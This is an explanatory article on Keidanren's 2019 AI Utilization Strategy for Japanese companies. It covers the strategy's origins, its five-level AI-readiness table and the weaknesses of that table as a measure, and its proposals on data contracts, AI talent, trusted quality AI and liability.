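# Keidanren's 2019 AI Utilization Strategy: For an AI-Ready Society

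## What is the strategy, and why did Keidanren write it?

Keidanren's *AI Utilization Strategy: For an AI-Ready Society* is a policy proposal on how Japanese companies, individuals and institutions should prepare to use artificial intelligence (AI). Keidanren, the Japan Business Federation, published it on 19 February 2019. Keidanren uses "AI-ready" to mean having the leadership, skills, data, systems and rules needed to use AI effectively. The best-known part of the proposal is a five-level table that companies can use to judge how ready they are.

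Keidanren represents large Japanese companies. Much of its work is getting businesses to agree on policy positions and proposing them to politicians and officials. On 1 April 2019 its members were 1,412 companies, 109 nationwide industrial associations and 47 regional economic organisations, according to Keidanren's *Annual Report 2019* (2019). The AI strategy was one of dozens of proposals it issued that fiscal year, and AI was the sixteenth of seventeen items in its growth programme for the next fiscal year.

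The heading for that programme was "Society 5.0", a name the Japanese government and Keidanren both use for a society that applies data and AI to social problems. It is meant to be the fifth stage of society, after the hunting, agrarian, industrial and information stages. In December 2017, Keidanren's *Strategy for Promoting Data Utilization to Realize Society 5.0* (2017) defined it as the use of data on problems in six fields, including disaster response, healthcare and manufacturing. In November 2018, Keidanren's *Society 5.0* (2018) widened the definition to a "creative society", in which digital technology and the imagination of diverse people together solve problems and create value. Keidanren also tied the idea to the United Nations Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), using the slogan "Society 5.0 for SDGs". The AI strategy named AI as the core technology for achieving Society 5.0.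 This goal is so broad that it rules out very few uses of AI, and the outline of the strategy sets no measure of whether Japan has reached it.

### Contents and readers

Keidanren issued a full proposal in Japanese and a slide outline in two languages, whose Japanese version is *AI活用戦略* (2019). The outline has four parts. The first gives background on the technology and "How Japan Can Win". The second lists five principles. The third, by far the longest, gives guidelines for making companies, individuals, and social systems and industrial platforms AI-ready. The fourth sets out social, technical and business frameworks for companies that want to expand AI in fields such as healthcare, energy, mobility, manufacturing and finance.

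Hiroaki Kitano, president of Sony Computer Science Laboratories and head of the task force behind the strategy, explained the frameworks to a Cabinet Office council nine days after publication. The Cabinet Office published his talk in the council's minutes, *人間中心のＡＩ社会原則会議議事録* (2019). He said that technology and business planning alone could be enough for many products, but that a company that neglects ethics and data policy will not get an AI product into practical use. Keidanren therefore advised companies to treat the social framework as a competitive strength rather than a cost.

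The strategy is primarily for companies. The outline closes by urging them to become AI-ready enterprises, and Kitano told the council that the task force had concentrated on what an industry body in particular should advocate. But the strategy is also lobbying, because only the government could carry out some of the recommendations, such as opening public data and reforming the education system.

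### From AI principles to a strategy for using AI

According to Kitano, work began in January 2018. The task force discussed the ethics of AI developers, but other bodies had already published principles for developers and a rough consensus existed, so it turned to how a company should use AI. Papers for a council meeting that May reflect the wider starting point. One handout names a Keidanren task force on AI *development* principles, while the slides refer to AI *utilization* principles.

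The government's council for drafting national AI principles held its first session on 8 May 2018, and the principles followed in March 2019. The minutes of that session, the Cabinet Office's *第1回 人間中心のＡＩ社会原則検討会議議事録* (2018), list Kitano as both head of the Keidanren task force and vice-chair of the council. Several people sat on both the task force and the council.

Kitano presented Keidanren's slides on principles for using AI to realise Society 5.0, *Society 5.0実現に向けたAI活用原則の策定について* (2018). Near the start, Keidanren wrote that Japanese companies were "a lap behind" in AI research and development. It then asked how society could recognise and control the risks of AI more accurately, what would best direct AI's power towards Society 5.0 and the SDGs, and what the winning pattern was in the race to develop it.

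Kitano clearly put competitiveness before ethics. He told the council that Japan was losing about 5–0 away from home and had to turn the tie around in the home leg. He said companies that lost the business would end up on American or Chinese platforms and have to follow the platform owners' ways, whatever ethical guidelines Japan had written. The task force still meant to ask what safeguards the rapid spread of AI required, rather than regulate for its own sake.

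The slides also give two aims for the task force. At home, it would make industry's position clear, since the existing Japanese principles, from the communications ministry and academic societies, reflected a mainly scholarly view. Abroad, it would put forward "Eastern and Japanese values". Keidanren had in mind the Partnership on AI, whose members included Amazon, Facebook, Google, Microsoft and many non-profit groups, and where it thought "Western" values were very prominent. Sony, a Japanese member, would take the task force's ideas to the Partnership. Little of this contrast survived in the outline of February 2019, which does not mention Eastern values and whose Japanese element is a list of industrial strengths. Kitano said Keidanren was following the Partnership's basic stance, that companies with AI have a responsibility to use it for society's benefit.

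Council members disagreed about whether Japan was losing in AI. Yutaka Matsuo, who chaired the Japan Deep Learning Association, thought that Japan might already have lost. A representative of Preferred Networks, a Japanese deep-learning company, replied that Japan was not losing at all if one thinks of AI as something added to existing technology. Koichi Hori, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, doubted that a council drafting principles for an international audience needed to talk much about Japan winning or losing. The later strategy rests on the same idea as the Preferred Networks reply, that Japan was behind in AI itself but perhaps not in the industries that would come to use it.

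The term "AI-ready" came from an argument in Keidanren's slides that companies must substantially revise their structure, workflows and business model to bring in AI effectively. Keidanren added that office work in Japanese organisations had low productivity, and that AI would widen the gap unless they found and reformed the root cause. It concluded that Society 5.0 required an "AI-Ready Society" and an "AI-Ready Company". By November 2018 it was using the term for organisations that had untangled their business processes and computer systems so that AI could work in them.

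### AI as Keidanren saw it in 2019

The outline's technical page describes deep learning at the start of 2019. Such systems work inductively, deriving rules from data instead of following rules that people write. The page says they therefore need large volumes of data, produce results that are hard to explain, and handle unfamiliar events poorly. They had already overtaken humans in parts of identification and prediction. (The official English version has "measurement" where the Japanese has "prediction".) Keidanren expected simulation to help where data were scarce, and looked forward to AI that would discover scientific knowledge. One of the page's two figures shows the mechanism of AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself.

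The strategy came out nearly four years before ChatGPT. The task force returned to the subject in June 2023, in Keidanren's *Using AI to Realize Society 5.0 for SDGs* (2023), this time taking generative AI into account. By then it was called the AI Utilization Strategy task force. Kitano still headed it that April, according to the Cabinet Office's list of council members, *「人間中心のＡＩ社会原則会議」議長、副議長及び構成員について* (2023).

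In 2019, Keidanren also saw an opportunity for Japanese companies in the weaknesses of deep learning. Kitano had argued in May 2018 that a deep-learning system must keep learning to become more accurate and adapt to changes in its surroundings and tasks. Somebody has to keep fitting the system to the place where it is used, and he thought Japanese companies were good at that.

### How Japan was to win

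The argument starts with AI's early commercial successes, which were online, in e-commerce and advertising optimisation. Kitano expected the next phase to take place in physical industries such as farming, medicine and machine tools. He thought companies with real-world data, real customers and their own sites would be strong there, and Japan had many such companies.

Keidanren then named three strengths of Japanese industry and gave each a new meaning for AI:

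- *Suriawase*, close integration, is the mutual adjustment of parts until they work well together. Here the parts are the workplace and cyberspace.
- *Genba-ryoku*, shop-floor skill, becomes the know-how to maintain the quality of data and to process them.
- *Sogo-ryoku*, comprehensive strength, is the ability to run everything as one integrated system.

Kitano gave an example from medicine. A company cannot simply build an AI for hospitals and install it, because the AI needs data that doctors label continuously during ordinary clinical work, without extra burden and with proper incentives. He had said in 2018 that whoever first establishes such a cycle of use and learning gains a barrier against competitors, and that latecomers will find it very hard to catch up.

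Keidanren concluded from this that companies should quickly convert their existing businesses so that AI and services become the starting point. The large technology companies were moving from cyberspace into the physical world, where they would compete with Japanese industry. Kitano had also warned that foreign platform companies could ask Japanese manufacturers for cheap hardware and terminals, and that the manufacturers would be unable to recover from that position.

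Keidanren gave very little evidence for this in the outline. Its two figures illustrate how AI works, and no data, company cases or references support the steps from there to a Japanese win. The shift to the physical world also appears in the *Society 5.0* proposal of November 2018, but Keidanren's source there was a lecture by Kitano at its own summer forum. Kazuto Ataka, then chief strategy officer of Yahoo Japan, made much the same case to the council in May 2018. His view was hardly independent, since he described his ideas as the direction that he, Kitano and others were considering in the task force.

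The claim about Japanese strengths is weaker still, because some of Keidanren's own material suggests the opposite. In its 2017 data strategy, Keidanren noted a trend towards smart manufacturing overseas and a lag in the use of factory data at home, and in its 2018 slides it complained of unproductive offices. The November 2018 proposal describes Japan's data as dispersed over many industries and companies, which would have to share it with one another before it became an advantage. Skill on the shop floor is a reason to think that a company could collect good data, but it does not show that the company has done so.

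The strategy also assumes that technology companies would find it harder to acquire the knowledge of a factory or a hospital than manufacturers would find it to acquire AI. The plan depends on this assumption, but Keidanren did not argue for it in the outline. If technology companies can buy that knowledge or learn it from their customers, Japanese companies will lose the second round of competition as they lost the first, even in industries they know well. The case for reorganising companies is stronger, because tangled processes and poor data would hold a company back whichever side had the advantage.

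### The five principles

Between the background and the guidelines stand the principles that gave the task force its original name:

1. Use AI to realise Society 5.0 for SDGs.
2. Use AI for diversity and inclusion.
3. Make society, industries and companies AI-ready.
4. Develop "trusted quality AI", meaning AI whose data, performance and operation users can rely on.
5. Promote an appropriate understanding of AI.

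These are aims more than rules. They don't prohibit any use of AI or specify what a company should do when, say, quality and speed conflict. Kitano's description of the second aim was the most concrete. He spoke of support for foreign workers, parents at home with small children, older and disabled people, and people wherever they live.

The idea behind the first principle is worded differently in Japanese and English. In Japanese, Keidanren called AI a *kōkyōzai*, the ordinary word for a public good. Economists use that term for something, such as street lighting, that one person can enjoy without leaving less for others and that is hard to stop anyone from using. The official English has "social good", which suggests only that AI should benefit society. The English fits the content better, because Keidanren said that countries and companies that possess AI have an obligation to use it to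 the full for humankind, but did not ask companies to make their AI free to all. Kitano treated the two terms as equivalent and translated *kōkyōzai* for the council as "AI as social goods". He said the task force had put the idea first because a discussion that begins with privacy and the other drawbacks of AI leads only to the reply that one had better give it up.

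## What makes a company AI-ready?

Keidanren answered this question with a one-page table annexed to the strategy. The table has five levels. For each one there is a short description of the whole company, followed by descriptions of four areas: management, specialists, employees, and systems and data. A company can look for the description that fits it in each area and see what lies one level up. The shorthand "AI × data", which recurs throughout, means using AI and data together in a business. In condensed form, the levels are as follows:

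| Level | Management | Specialists | Employees | Systems and data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **5.** Established as AI-powered | Chief officers who understand AI and data lead the renewal of the company and its industry, and promote cooperation with other companies | All engineers combine AI with knowledge of their own field; the company has leading people in technology and research | Everyone has a grounding in science, AI and data and works with experts; middle-ranking staff contribute capital and contacts | Everything, including the physical world, is available as data in real time; the company shares some AI functions and sells others |
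| **4.** From AI-ready to AI-powered | Top management includes people who can put AI to use in the business; investment continues until the company is AI-ready | Work begins on cutting-edge topics in development and research | More than half are highly AI-literate; staff have settled data and ethics issues and comply with the rules; AI is changing how they work | Operational and analytical systems work together smoothly; most operational data are open to analysis in near real time |
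| **3.** Becoming AI-ready | AI is part of business strategy; management commits money and trains senior staff | A considerable number can analyse data and build AI; the company can develop its own | AI use is thorough in daily work, with procedures and tools; staff training begins | Workflows and business models exist as data; work on an analytical platform begins |
| **2.** Early stage | Management sees AI's potential and announces a direction, but has no concrete strategy; data and ethics issues are unresolved | A few understand AI and data, and apply existing technology with outside partners | Some know the basics; hiring of AI specialists begins | Some tasks make full use of AI; some data are fit for analysis; none cover customer behaviour or the physical world |
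| **1.** Not yet started | Management does not understand AI or see how it will affect the company | Contractors handle most systems; the IT department is a go-between | Staff rely on experience and intuition, and meet problems with more people and hours | Old systems have become bloated; collecting and combining data takes years |

### From outsourced IT to reshaping an industry

At level 1, people in the company may discuss AI methods, but the company has not started using AI and data to run, renew or create any business. Its IT department relays messages between contractors and the rest of the company. Extracting and combining data from the old systems takes years, so even a keen manager would have little data to use.

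A company reaches level 2 by gaining experience with AI on a few simple tasks, with help from outside experts. Its data still come from its existing systems, and it has no data on customer behavior or what happens in its physical surroundings. Keidanren's argument for how Japan would win depends on this kind of real-world data, but a company has it in full only at level 5.

The main change at level 3 is that the company can do the work itself, because it employs a considerable number of people who can analyse data and build AI systems. It is close to automating its existing workflows and begins to use AI strategically. Keidanren wants the company to choose between AI and other tools according to the field of work. One such tool is robotic process automation (RPA), software that repeats fixed steps on a computer, such as copying figures from one form into another.

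At level 4, AI becomes a driver of value in the core business. For example, customers might buy a manufacturer's machine tools because the machines predict their own breakdowns. Using AI to process the manufacturer's invoices would be a level 3 achievement, because it automates a workflow. The data requirements also change at level 4, since the operational systems that record orders and production have to feed the analytical systems almost immediately.

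At level 5, all of the company's businesses run on AI and data, and it sets out to fundamentally change its industry, which Keidanren labels with the English word "disruption". In areas where companies in the industry cooperate, it offers AI functions through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program use another, and helps build common platforms. In areas where they compete, it develops its own AI and turns it into services. This division suits a country whose data are spread across many companies, but the table contains no guidance on which fields are for cooperation and which are for competition.

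### Ready for what?

The strategy's scale continues past the "AI-ready" of its subtitle to a further stage, AI-powered. Levels 1 to 3 lead up to AI-ready, level 4 is the move from AI-ready to AI-powered, and at level 5 the company is established as AI-powered. Keidanren gives the same order in the outline, where companies first learn to use AI and data effectively and then apply AI in all their operations. In October 2023, Keidanren made the AI-powered stage the goal of a second strategy, for companies and a society "beyond AI-ready".

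No level is simply "AI-ready", and it is hard to tell when a company becomes so. The label of level 4 suggests that a company is ready by the time it enters that level. But the management column for level 4 says the company keeps investing "until it becomes AI-ready", which suggests that it is not ready yet.

The confusion probably comes from an earlier use of the term. On 1 June 2018, Kazuto Ataka of Yahoo Japan gave the Cabinet Office council a tentative definition in *"AI ready"とは何か* (2018). His slides describe society as a whole in two columns, "Not this" and "But this". Under "Not this", extracting data can take a month, integrating them six months and cleaning them a year, and companies can do nothing with AI without outside vendors. Under "But this", most data are available in near real time and the country keeps investing until it is thoroughly AI-ready.

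Much of this wording reappears in Keidanren's annexed table, with the "Not this" entries mostly at levels 1 and 2 and the "But this" entries mostly at levels 4 and 5. Ataka therefore used "AI-ready" for the goal, roughly what Keidanren later called "AI-powered". He also put merely replacing human work with machines under "Not this", calling it use with zero imagination, whereas in Keidanren's table automating existing workflows is a large part of what a company achieves at level 3.

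The earlier slides also explain an odd entry at level 5, where middle-ranking employees contribute capital and contacts, even though few employees supply their employer with capital. Ataka was describing older people in society at large, who would vouch for a younger generation comfortable with AI, introduce them to others and put up money.

Later writers have drawn the line between the two stages more clearly. Miho Tanabe (2025), an economist at the Daiwa Institute of Research, related them to digital transformation (DX) in *企業は AI 利活用で DX の教訓を活かせるか*. DX means changing a company's business model and organisation by means of digital technology, and she divides the path to it into three steps:

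- Digitisation turns paper and physical records into data. This is the early part of becoming AI-ready.
- Digitalisation makes work more efficient. At this point the AI-ready environment is in place, and AI can automate tasks or support customer service.
- Digital transformation changes the business model itself. AI now helps with management decisions and creates new kinds of value.

Tanabe treats AI-ready as the foundation laid in the first two steps, but concedes that it could also belong in the third because it includes changes in a company's culture. Her division roughly matches the step from level 3 to level 4, where the difference matters most in practice. The Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a Japanese government agency, found in *DX 動向 2026* (2026) that AI was spreading among Japanese companies but mainly made existing work faster and more efficient.

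### One company, several possible levels

A company can be at different levels in the four areas. At a hypothetical pump manufacturer, engineers have turned the factory's workflows into data and begun to build a platform for analysing them, so systems and data are at level 3. A few specialists understand AI and apply existing tools with an outside partner, which is level 2. Some employees know the basics and the company has begun to hire AI specialists, which is also level 2. The directors do not understand AI and doubt that it will affect the pump business, so management is at level 1.

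The manufacturer's lowest score is 1, its average is (1 + 2 + 2 + 3) / 4 = 2, and its highest is 3. Keidanren gives no rule, in the table or the outline, for combining the four areas, so the manufacturer could defend any of these numbers as its level. It could also ignore the separate areas and pick the overall description that fits best, which would probably be the small trials of level 2.

Using a company's lowest score as its overall score assumes that the weakest area holds back the rest. There is a good case for this, since directors who see no use for AI are unlikely to pay for it even after the engineers have finished their platform. Averaging the scores assumes that good systems can make up for uninterested directors. The highest score shows only how far one part of the company has progressed.

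The average also depends on how much each area counts. If management counts twice, the average falls to 1.8, and if systems count twice, it rises to 2.2. Another difficulty is that the levels only give an order. Level 3 is above level 2, but the table doesn't show whether the step between them is as large as the step from 1 to 2.

The size of the steps between levels can change which of two companies has the higher average. Suppose a competitor of the pump manufacturer is at level 2 in all four areas. With the levels numbered 1, 2 and 3, both companies average 2. If the step from level 2 to level 3 is really twice as large as the step from level 1 to level 2, the values should be 1, 2 and 4, and the manufacturer averages 2.25 while the competitor averages 2. If the first step is twice as large as the second, the values should be 1, 3 and 4, and the manufacturer averages 2.75 while the competitor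 averages 3. The averages can't show which company is more ready unless the size of the steps is known.

The four separate scores are more useful than any of these totals because the manufacturer can see from them that its directors are the problem, which an average of 2 would have hidden. The entries above the directors' current level suggest that management should first understand what AI could do for the business and announce a direction, then include AI in the strategy and fund it.

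### How well does the scale measure readiness?

Most of the thresholds are vague. At level 2 "a few" specialists understand AI, and at level 3 "a considerable number" do, but a company with 50 engineers and one with 5,000 could read these phrases very differently. Level 4 requires more than half of employees to be highly AI-literate, but Keidanren does not define high literacy in the table. The wording at level 5 is absolute. All engineers must combine AI with their own field and everything must exist as data, so perhaps no company qualifies if the requirements are taken literally.

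Most of the entries also contain two or three conditions, and a company may meet only some of them. At level 3, for example, employees use AI thoroughly in their daily work while the company is just starting to train them. Many companies would train their employees first, and one that has trained its whole staff but still hardly uses AI has no obvious place on the scale.

Keidanren offers no evidence in the table that companies at higher levels do better. This scale would make the claim hard to test, because some of the results are part of the definitions. For example, a level 4 company is defined as one that raises its corporate value through AI and data, so a survey finding that level 4 companies had gained more value from AI than level 2 companies would be true partly by definition. A proper test would measure skills, data and leadership first, and profits or productivity separately afterwards.

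The scale also sets the same path for every industry, towards disruption. A regional water utility and an online retailer have different reasons to use AI, and the utility may have no industry to reshape. It could do well to stop at level 3, with reliable automation and staff who understand it. A company can choose between AI and RPA for particular tasks, but the scale still treats level 5 as the goal for the company as a whole. Reaching level 5 also partly depends on being ahead of others, because not every company can lead its industry's renewal.

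The treatment of data and ethics is a more serious weakness. Level 2 lists these issues under management as unresolved, and level 4 lists them under employees as settled and complied with. Level 3 does not mention them, although by then the company uses AI thoroughly in daily work and can develop its own. A company could follow the scale faithfully and automate decisions about customers or staff before settling which data it may use.

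This conflicts with Keidanren's own advice in the outline, which tells companies to consider privacy, security and human rights from the design stage of products and services. That would put the work at level 2, when the first systems go into use. The move from the management column to the employee column is also strange, since directors normally set a company's data policy. Ataka's slides may again be the explanation. In them, most citizens are highly literate and society has resolved its privacy problems. The level 4 entry for employees combines the same two ideas, with staff in place of citizens.

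The DX Promotion Indicators, another Japanese scale, show how some of these gaps could be filled. Companies use them to rate themselves from 0 to 5 and send the results to IPA. Each indicator has its own definitions of the levels, and the form has fields for planned actions and the evidence behind each rating. In its report on the 2025 results, IPA says that companies should use the levels to understand their position and set targets, and that a high level is not the aim. IPA also discloses that the levels only give a ranking, and that it treats the steps between them as equal in order to calculate averages. The pump manufacturer's average needs the same assumption.

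Companies still rate themselves on the indicators, so they may still be tempted to rate themselves generously. The indicators also take more work than Keidanren's one-page table, which may be a better starting point for a company that has never discussed AI seriously. Directors, engineers and personnel managers could each fill in the table and compare their answers. If the directors put the company's data at level 4 and the engineers put them at level 1, the company has found an important disagreement, even without exact thresholds. Keidanren wrote in 2023 that it had been encouraging companies to take steps to become AI-ready, and the table is much better suited to that purpose than to ranking companies.

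### The Chubu Economic Federation's version

In September 2020, another business group turned the scale into something closer to a ranking. The Chubu Economic Federation (2020), which represents companies in central Japan, used it in a report on preparing ordinary staff for digital work. It attached a type of company to each level:

| Level | Type of company |
|---|---|
| 5 | GAFA (Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon), Alibaba and similar companies |
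| 4 | Companies at the leading edge of using technology |
| 3 | Medium-sized and large internet companies, and start-ups |
| 2 | Japanese companies with relatively advanced efforts |
| 1 | Most Japanese companies |

These types do not appear in Keidanren's table. The Chubu federation said that it had referred to Keidanren's strategy in writing its version and that it was responsible for the wording. It also changed some of the content. In its version, AI at level 2 only replaces existing human work, and level 1 includes the same delays in extracting, integrating and cleaning data that Ataka had listed in 2018.

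The Chubu federation judged that most Japanese companies were likely still at level 1, and that even large companies with a reputation for being advanced were likely at level 2. It thought the same of local governments and of many schools and hospitals. It cited other research on Japan's low productivity and scope for automation, but no survey that had placed companies on the five levels. Low productivity is a reason to suspect that companies use technology poorly, but it doesn't show which level a particular company is at.

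Naming types of company makes the scale easier to picture. A director who cannot tell what "a considerable number" of AI staff means will have some idea of how an internet company works. But it also encourages people to judge a company by its type, and a start-up does not necessarily have good data or trained employees. With GAFA and Alibaba at the top, the scale also gives Japanese manufacturers a model based largely on online platforms, whereas Keidanren had hoped that Japan would win through factories, hospitals and other physical workplaces.

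The Chubu federation also reduced the four areas to two, systems and employees. It moved much of the material on specialists into systems and dropped management as a separate area. This is surprising because the same report attributes much of the delay to management. It describes executives who know that DX is important but cannot work out a strategy and hand almost everything to IT vendors. Under this version, the invented pump manufacturer would score about level 2 or 3, and the directors' score of 1 would no longer appear.

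The report's practical advice also differs from Keidanren's scale, which expects a company to build up its own AI developers by level 3. The Chubu federation pointed to services and tools that let people without special training create and use AI, and thought that most companies more immediately needed staff who could spot a useful technology and make it work in their own jobs. This seems a more realistic aim for a small manufacturer. In-house development may also be a poor test of readiness, since a company that buys good tools and uses them well might never pass it.

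Keidanren later surveyed its members for its March 2026 proposal on smart manufacturing, *DX と GX による製造業のスマート化を起点とした産業の進化と多様化*, and sorted their DX efforts into steps. The answers clustered at steps 2, 3 and 5. These DX steps don't correspond to Keidanren's AI-readiness levels, so the answers neither confirm nor refute the 2020 judgement.

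## What did it recommend on data, talent and regulation?

A company can retrain staff and replace old systems on its own, but it also needs other organisations' data, graduates who understand AI, and rules its customers trust. Keidanren addressed these needs in its guidelines for individuals and for what it called social systems and industrial platforms.

### Data

Keidanren wanted national and local governments to publish their data in standard formats and through APIs. For example, if a delivery company wanted to plan its routes around roadworks in fifty towns and every town published a different kind of document, someone would have to copy out fifty lists each week. With a common format and an API, the company's software could collect the lists automatically.

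Company data also pose a legal problem, which the lawyer Kazuhiro Iwatani explained in a July lecture, *データ・ＡＩに関する契約と改正不正競争防止法* (2019). Under Japanese law, the owner of a machine can demand it back from anyone who takes it, without a contract or proof of fault. Nobody can own data in this sense because they are intangible, so in principle anyone with access to them can use them freely. A company that wants to control its data must keep others from accessing them, or bind each recipient with a contract that specifies the data and the permitted uses.

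Keidanren recommended that companies set data-use rights flexibly by contract, to remove the fear that shared data will leak or help a rival. For example, a machine-tool maker and a customer could agree that the maker may use vibration data from the customer's factory to improve its machines but may not pass the data to competitors.

The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) had already published a guideline on such contracts in June 2018, *AI・データの利用に関する契約ガイドライン* (2018). According to METI, a Keidanren representative sat on the study group for the guideline, along with members from Toyota and several trade associations. A working group of lawyers and academics drew on eleven cases that companies submitted, six about data and five about AI.

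Skill with contracts seems to matter, though the evidence is limited. Toshiya Watanabe and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 6,278 companies for *企業において発生するデータの管理と活用に関する研究* (2018) and received 562 valid responses. Companies got better results from data if they could handle contract templates well, designed their data carefully and dealt smoothly with the other parties. But only 9% of the companies gave usable answers, and well-run companies may be good at both contracts and data.

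Keidanren also recommended open APIs between companies and industries, because a company with a contract to use data still needs a technical way to get them. The Japan Association of New Economy (2026), another business group, described a case in a submission on rules that hold back AI. One of its members has an AI that predicts behavioural and psychological symptoms of dementia with about 80% accuracy and suggests care to prevent them. The AI analyses vital signs, living conditions and past care records, but many of the programs that hold such records publish no API for outside software and restrict exports in standard formats.

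The association was speaking for its own member, but the case shows a gap in Keidanren's proposal. The outline does not explain what should happen if a software maker refuses both the contract and the API. A software maker has a reason to refuse, since it may keep more customers if their data are hard to move.

In its last data proposal, Keidanren wanted research and new arrangements to help companies distribute and reuse trained models. A trained model is the set of numerical values that a system has learned from data, and another company can use it without collecting the same data and repeating the training.

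One obstacle is disagreement between customers and vendors over rights. The customer often supplies the data and the vendor the technical skill, so both have a claim to the result. Storia Law, a Japanese law firm, lists three possible agreements on intellectual property: the vendor owns all the rights, the customer owns them, or they share them. A vendor without rights may be unable to reuse the model for its next client, and a customer without rights may find that its know-how benefits a competitor. In another article, the firm calls failed negotiations over AI development contracts a large obstacle to AI development in Japan.

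All of these proposals concern conditions outside the company. In April 2019, the Kansai Association of Corporate Executives' paper *データ利活用戦略による新たなフロンティアの開拓へ* listed five obstacles to data use, only one of which was poor external conditions. The others were managers' lack of awareness, a weak ability to create markets, inadequate organisation and a shortage of talent.

### Talent

Keidanren divided people into top researchers, engineers and ordinary users. For researchers, it proposed training outside the existing curriculum, joint work with every academic discipline, and international centres that would grow out of AI conferences. It also wanted a system that gives top people the recognition they deserve. That is the meaning of the Japanese text, though the official English translation, "accurate assessments", sounds more like testing.

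The most ambitious proposal for engineers was a new discipline, "AI engineering", to help those from different backgrounds use AI. Keidanren also wanted to treat AI quality as an engineering problem and develop a systematic body of techniques for it. An engineer can calculate the load on a bridge from known rules, but cannot check a deep-learning system in the same way because it derives its rules from data. Keidanren's outline included no syllabus, but the new discipline would presumably need common methods for selecting data, testing systems and noticing when their performance declines.

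It also proposed double majors that combine AI with a field such as medicine, finance, law or the arts. Someone trained in both AI and medicine could build a model and recognise misleading hospital records. It proposed retraining engineers who left university before such courses existed. Industry, universities and government would jointly accredit AI courses so employers could tell what a certificate was worth.

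For users, Keidanren wanted the education system reformed to give everyone AI literacy, supported by a broader liberal arts education. It also wanted people to use their personal data on their own initiative to improve society, and society to use AI as a "technology for inclusion".

The plan covers people at every level, but in the outline Keidanren did not estimate how many researchers or engineers Japan lacked, or ask who would teach the new courses. In March 2019, experts advising the government proposed a similar division into literacy, applied and expert education, along with accreditation, in a draft published by the Cabinet Office.

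### Trusted quality AI

Keidanren also called for "trusted quality AI", a term it kept in its 2023 principles, because better data and more engineers would not be enough if people distrusted the results. It divided the work of building trust into setting goals, establishing trust in data and AI, and maintaining security in operation.

METI's *Guidance on the Interpretation and Application of Civil Liability* (2026) illustrates these parts with a hypothetical case. A property company uses an AI to score people who apply to rent a home. The AI's bias puts women at a severe disadvantage, and the developer has neither corrected it nor told the property company. An employee of the company follows the AI's assessment and rejects a woman's application.

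**Setting goals** means that a company states what social purpose its AI serves and what its stance on AI is, and then acts on both. If the property company states that the score should predict unpaid rent, it can check whether each factor helps predict it.

**Trust in data and AI** starts with the reliability of the data. Keidanren also called for fairness, accountability and transparency, but did not define them in the outline. There are more detailed definitions in AIネットワーク社会推進会議's *報告書 2019（案）* (2019), a draft report by an expert council at the communications ministry:

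- Fairness has several possible criteria. The property company could aim to accept men and women at the same rate, or to predict unpaid rent equally well for both, and these aims can conflict.
- Transparency concerns whether people can verify what a system did and explain its decisions. It does not require a company to disclose its algorithm, source code or training data.
- Accountability means identifying who is responsible, giving the people affected a proper explanation, and compensating them where necessary.

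Keidanren wanted companies to tell users about the characteristics of their AI, and it supported research on explainable AI, methods that show why a system produced a result. It did not say that companies should avoid systems whose results nobody can explain, even for decisions about housing or jobs.

Keidanren also asked for rules that balance using personal data with protecting it. The rental case shows why this is difficult. The property company could protect applicants' privacy by not recording their sex, but that would make it harder to discover that its AI was rejecting women. The outline does not specify where the balance should lie.

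**Security in operation** concerns the safety and dependability of the whole system, including the people and equipment around the AI. Keidanren recommended that companies consider privacy, security and human rights from the design stage. A developer that tests an AI system for bias before selling it can correct the system before it harms anyone. For disputes and accidents, Keidanren recommended contracts between the parties, better insurance and investigation of the causes.

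### Are social rules a competitive strength?

Keidanren then arranged much of this advice into three frameworks for companies that want to expand AI in a particular field:

- The *social* framework consists of ethics education, internal rules on AI, data policies, and work with government and users on the law.
- The *business* framework consists of platforms for particular fields and cooperation across industries.
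- The *technical* framework consists of trusted quality AI and technology that supports diversity and inclusion.

The frameworks are meant to constrain and support one another. For example, business expansion should stay within ethical principles, and companies should study technical safeguards. Keidanren claims that the social framework is a competitive strength rather than a burden.

This is plausible when the customer bears the risk. A hospital, for example, has good reason to choose a supplier with a clear data policy, because a leak of patient records would damage the hospital itself. It may also be willing to share more data with a supplier it trusts, which would help the supplier improve its product.

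The claim is weaker when the harm falls on someone other than the buyer. A property company chooses the screening AI, but the rejected applicants suffer from its bias. They cannot choose a fairer developer, and most will never learn how the AI scored them. A developer that pays for careful testing could lose the sale to a cheaper competitor. In such markets, following social rules is a cost to the developer, at least until the law or public pressure makes every developer pay it.

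### Who was to act?

| Proposal | Who would have to act |
|---|---|
| Open and standardise public data | National and local governments |
| Set data-use rights and liability by contract | The parties involved, mainly companies |
| Open APIs and distribute trained models | Not specified; in practice companies and researchers |
| Reform education | Not specified; in practice government, schools and universities |
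| Accredit AI courses and build international centres | Industry, universities and government together |
| Introduce ethics education, internal rules and data policies | Companies |
| Explore new legal frameworks | Companies with government and users |
| Balance the use and protection of personal data | Not specified; in practice mainly government |
| Improve insurance and investigate accidents | Not specified |

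Keidanren attached no budget, deadline or numerical target to any of these proposals in the outline. It committed itself only to promoting AI in specific sectors. This vagueness makes the proposals easy for a large membership to support but hard to check. For example, a local government could claim to have followed the advice after opening a single dataset.

### Contracts and the people outside them

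There were practical grounds for Keidanren's preference for contracts. METI wrote in its 2018 guideline that AI raised new questions about rights and liability, and that the law on them was often unclear, so the parties had a strong need to settle them by contract. Two companies can also write a contract to suit their own project, whereas a general law has to cover products as different as invoice software and hospital robots.

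The task force took the same position in May 2019, when it commented on the communications ministry's planned guidelines for using AI. It accepted that they would not be binding but feared they would still discourage companies. Keidanren asked the ministry to choose a title that presented the document as a discussion of issues, define which technologies it covered, and separate minimum requirements from recommendations. It also asked the ministry to consider recommending clear contracts among businesses and between businesses and consumers.

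The request to separate minimum requirements from recommendations was sensible, but Keidanren had not separated them in its own outline either. In its later draft report, the council still called the document "AI utilization guidelines" and described it as a reference for companies writing their own AI principles.

Contracts work best for companies with good lawyers and some bargaining power. Writing about a contract checklist that METI published in February 2025, the law firm Baker McKenzie notes that businesses unfamiliar with AI may struggle to get the clauses they need. Consumers are in an even weaker position, since they can usually only accept a company's standard terms or go elsewhere.

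The more fundamental problem is that the injured person may have no contract. In the rental case, the applicant has no contract with the developer, and she has no lease because the property company rejected her. The two companies can agree on which of them will pay a claim, but they cannot waive her rights. METI describes tort law, which covers wrongs outside contracts, as the main remedy for such third parties.

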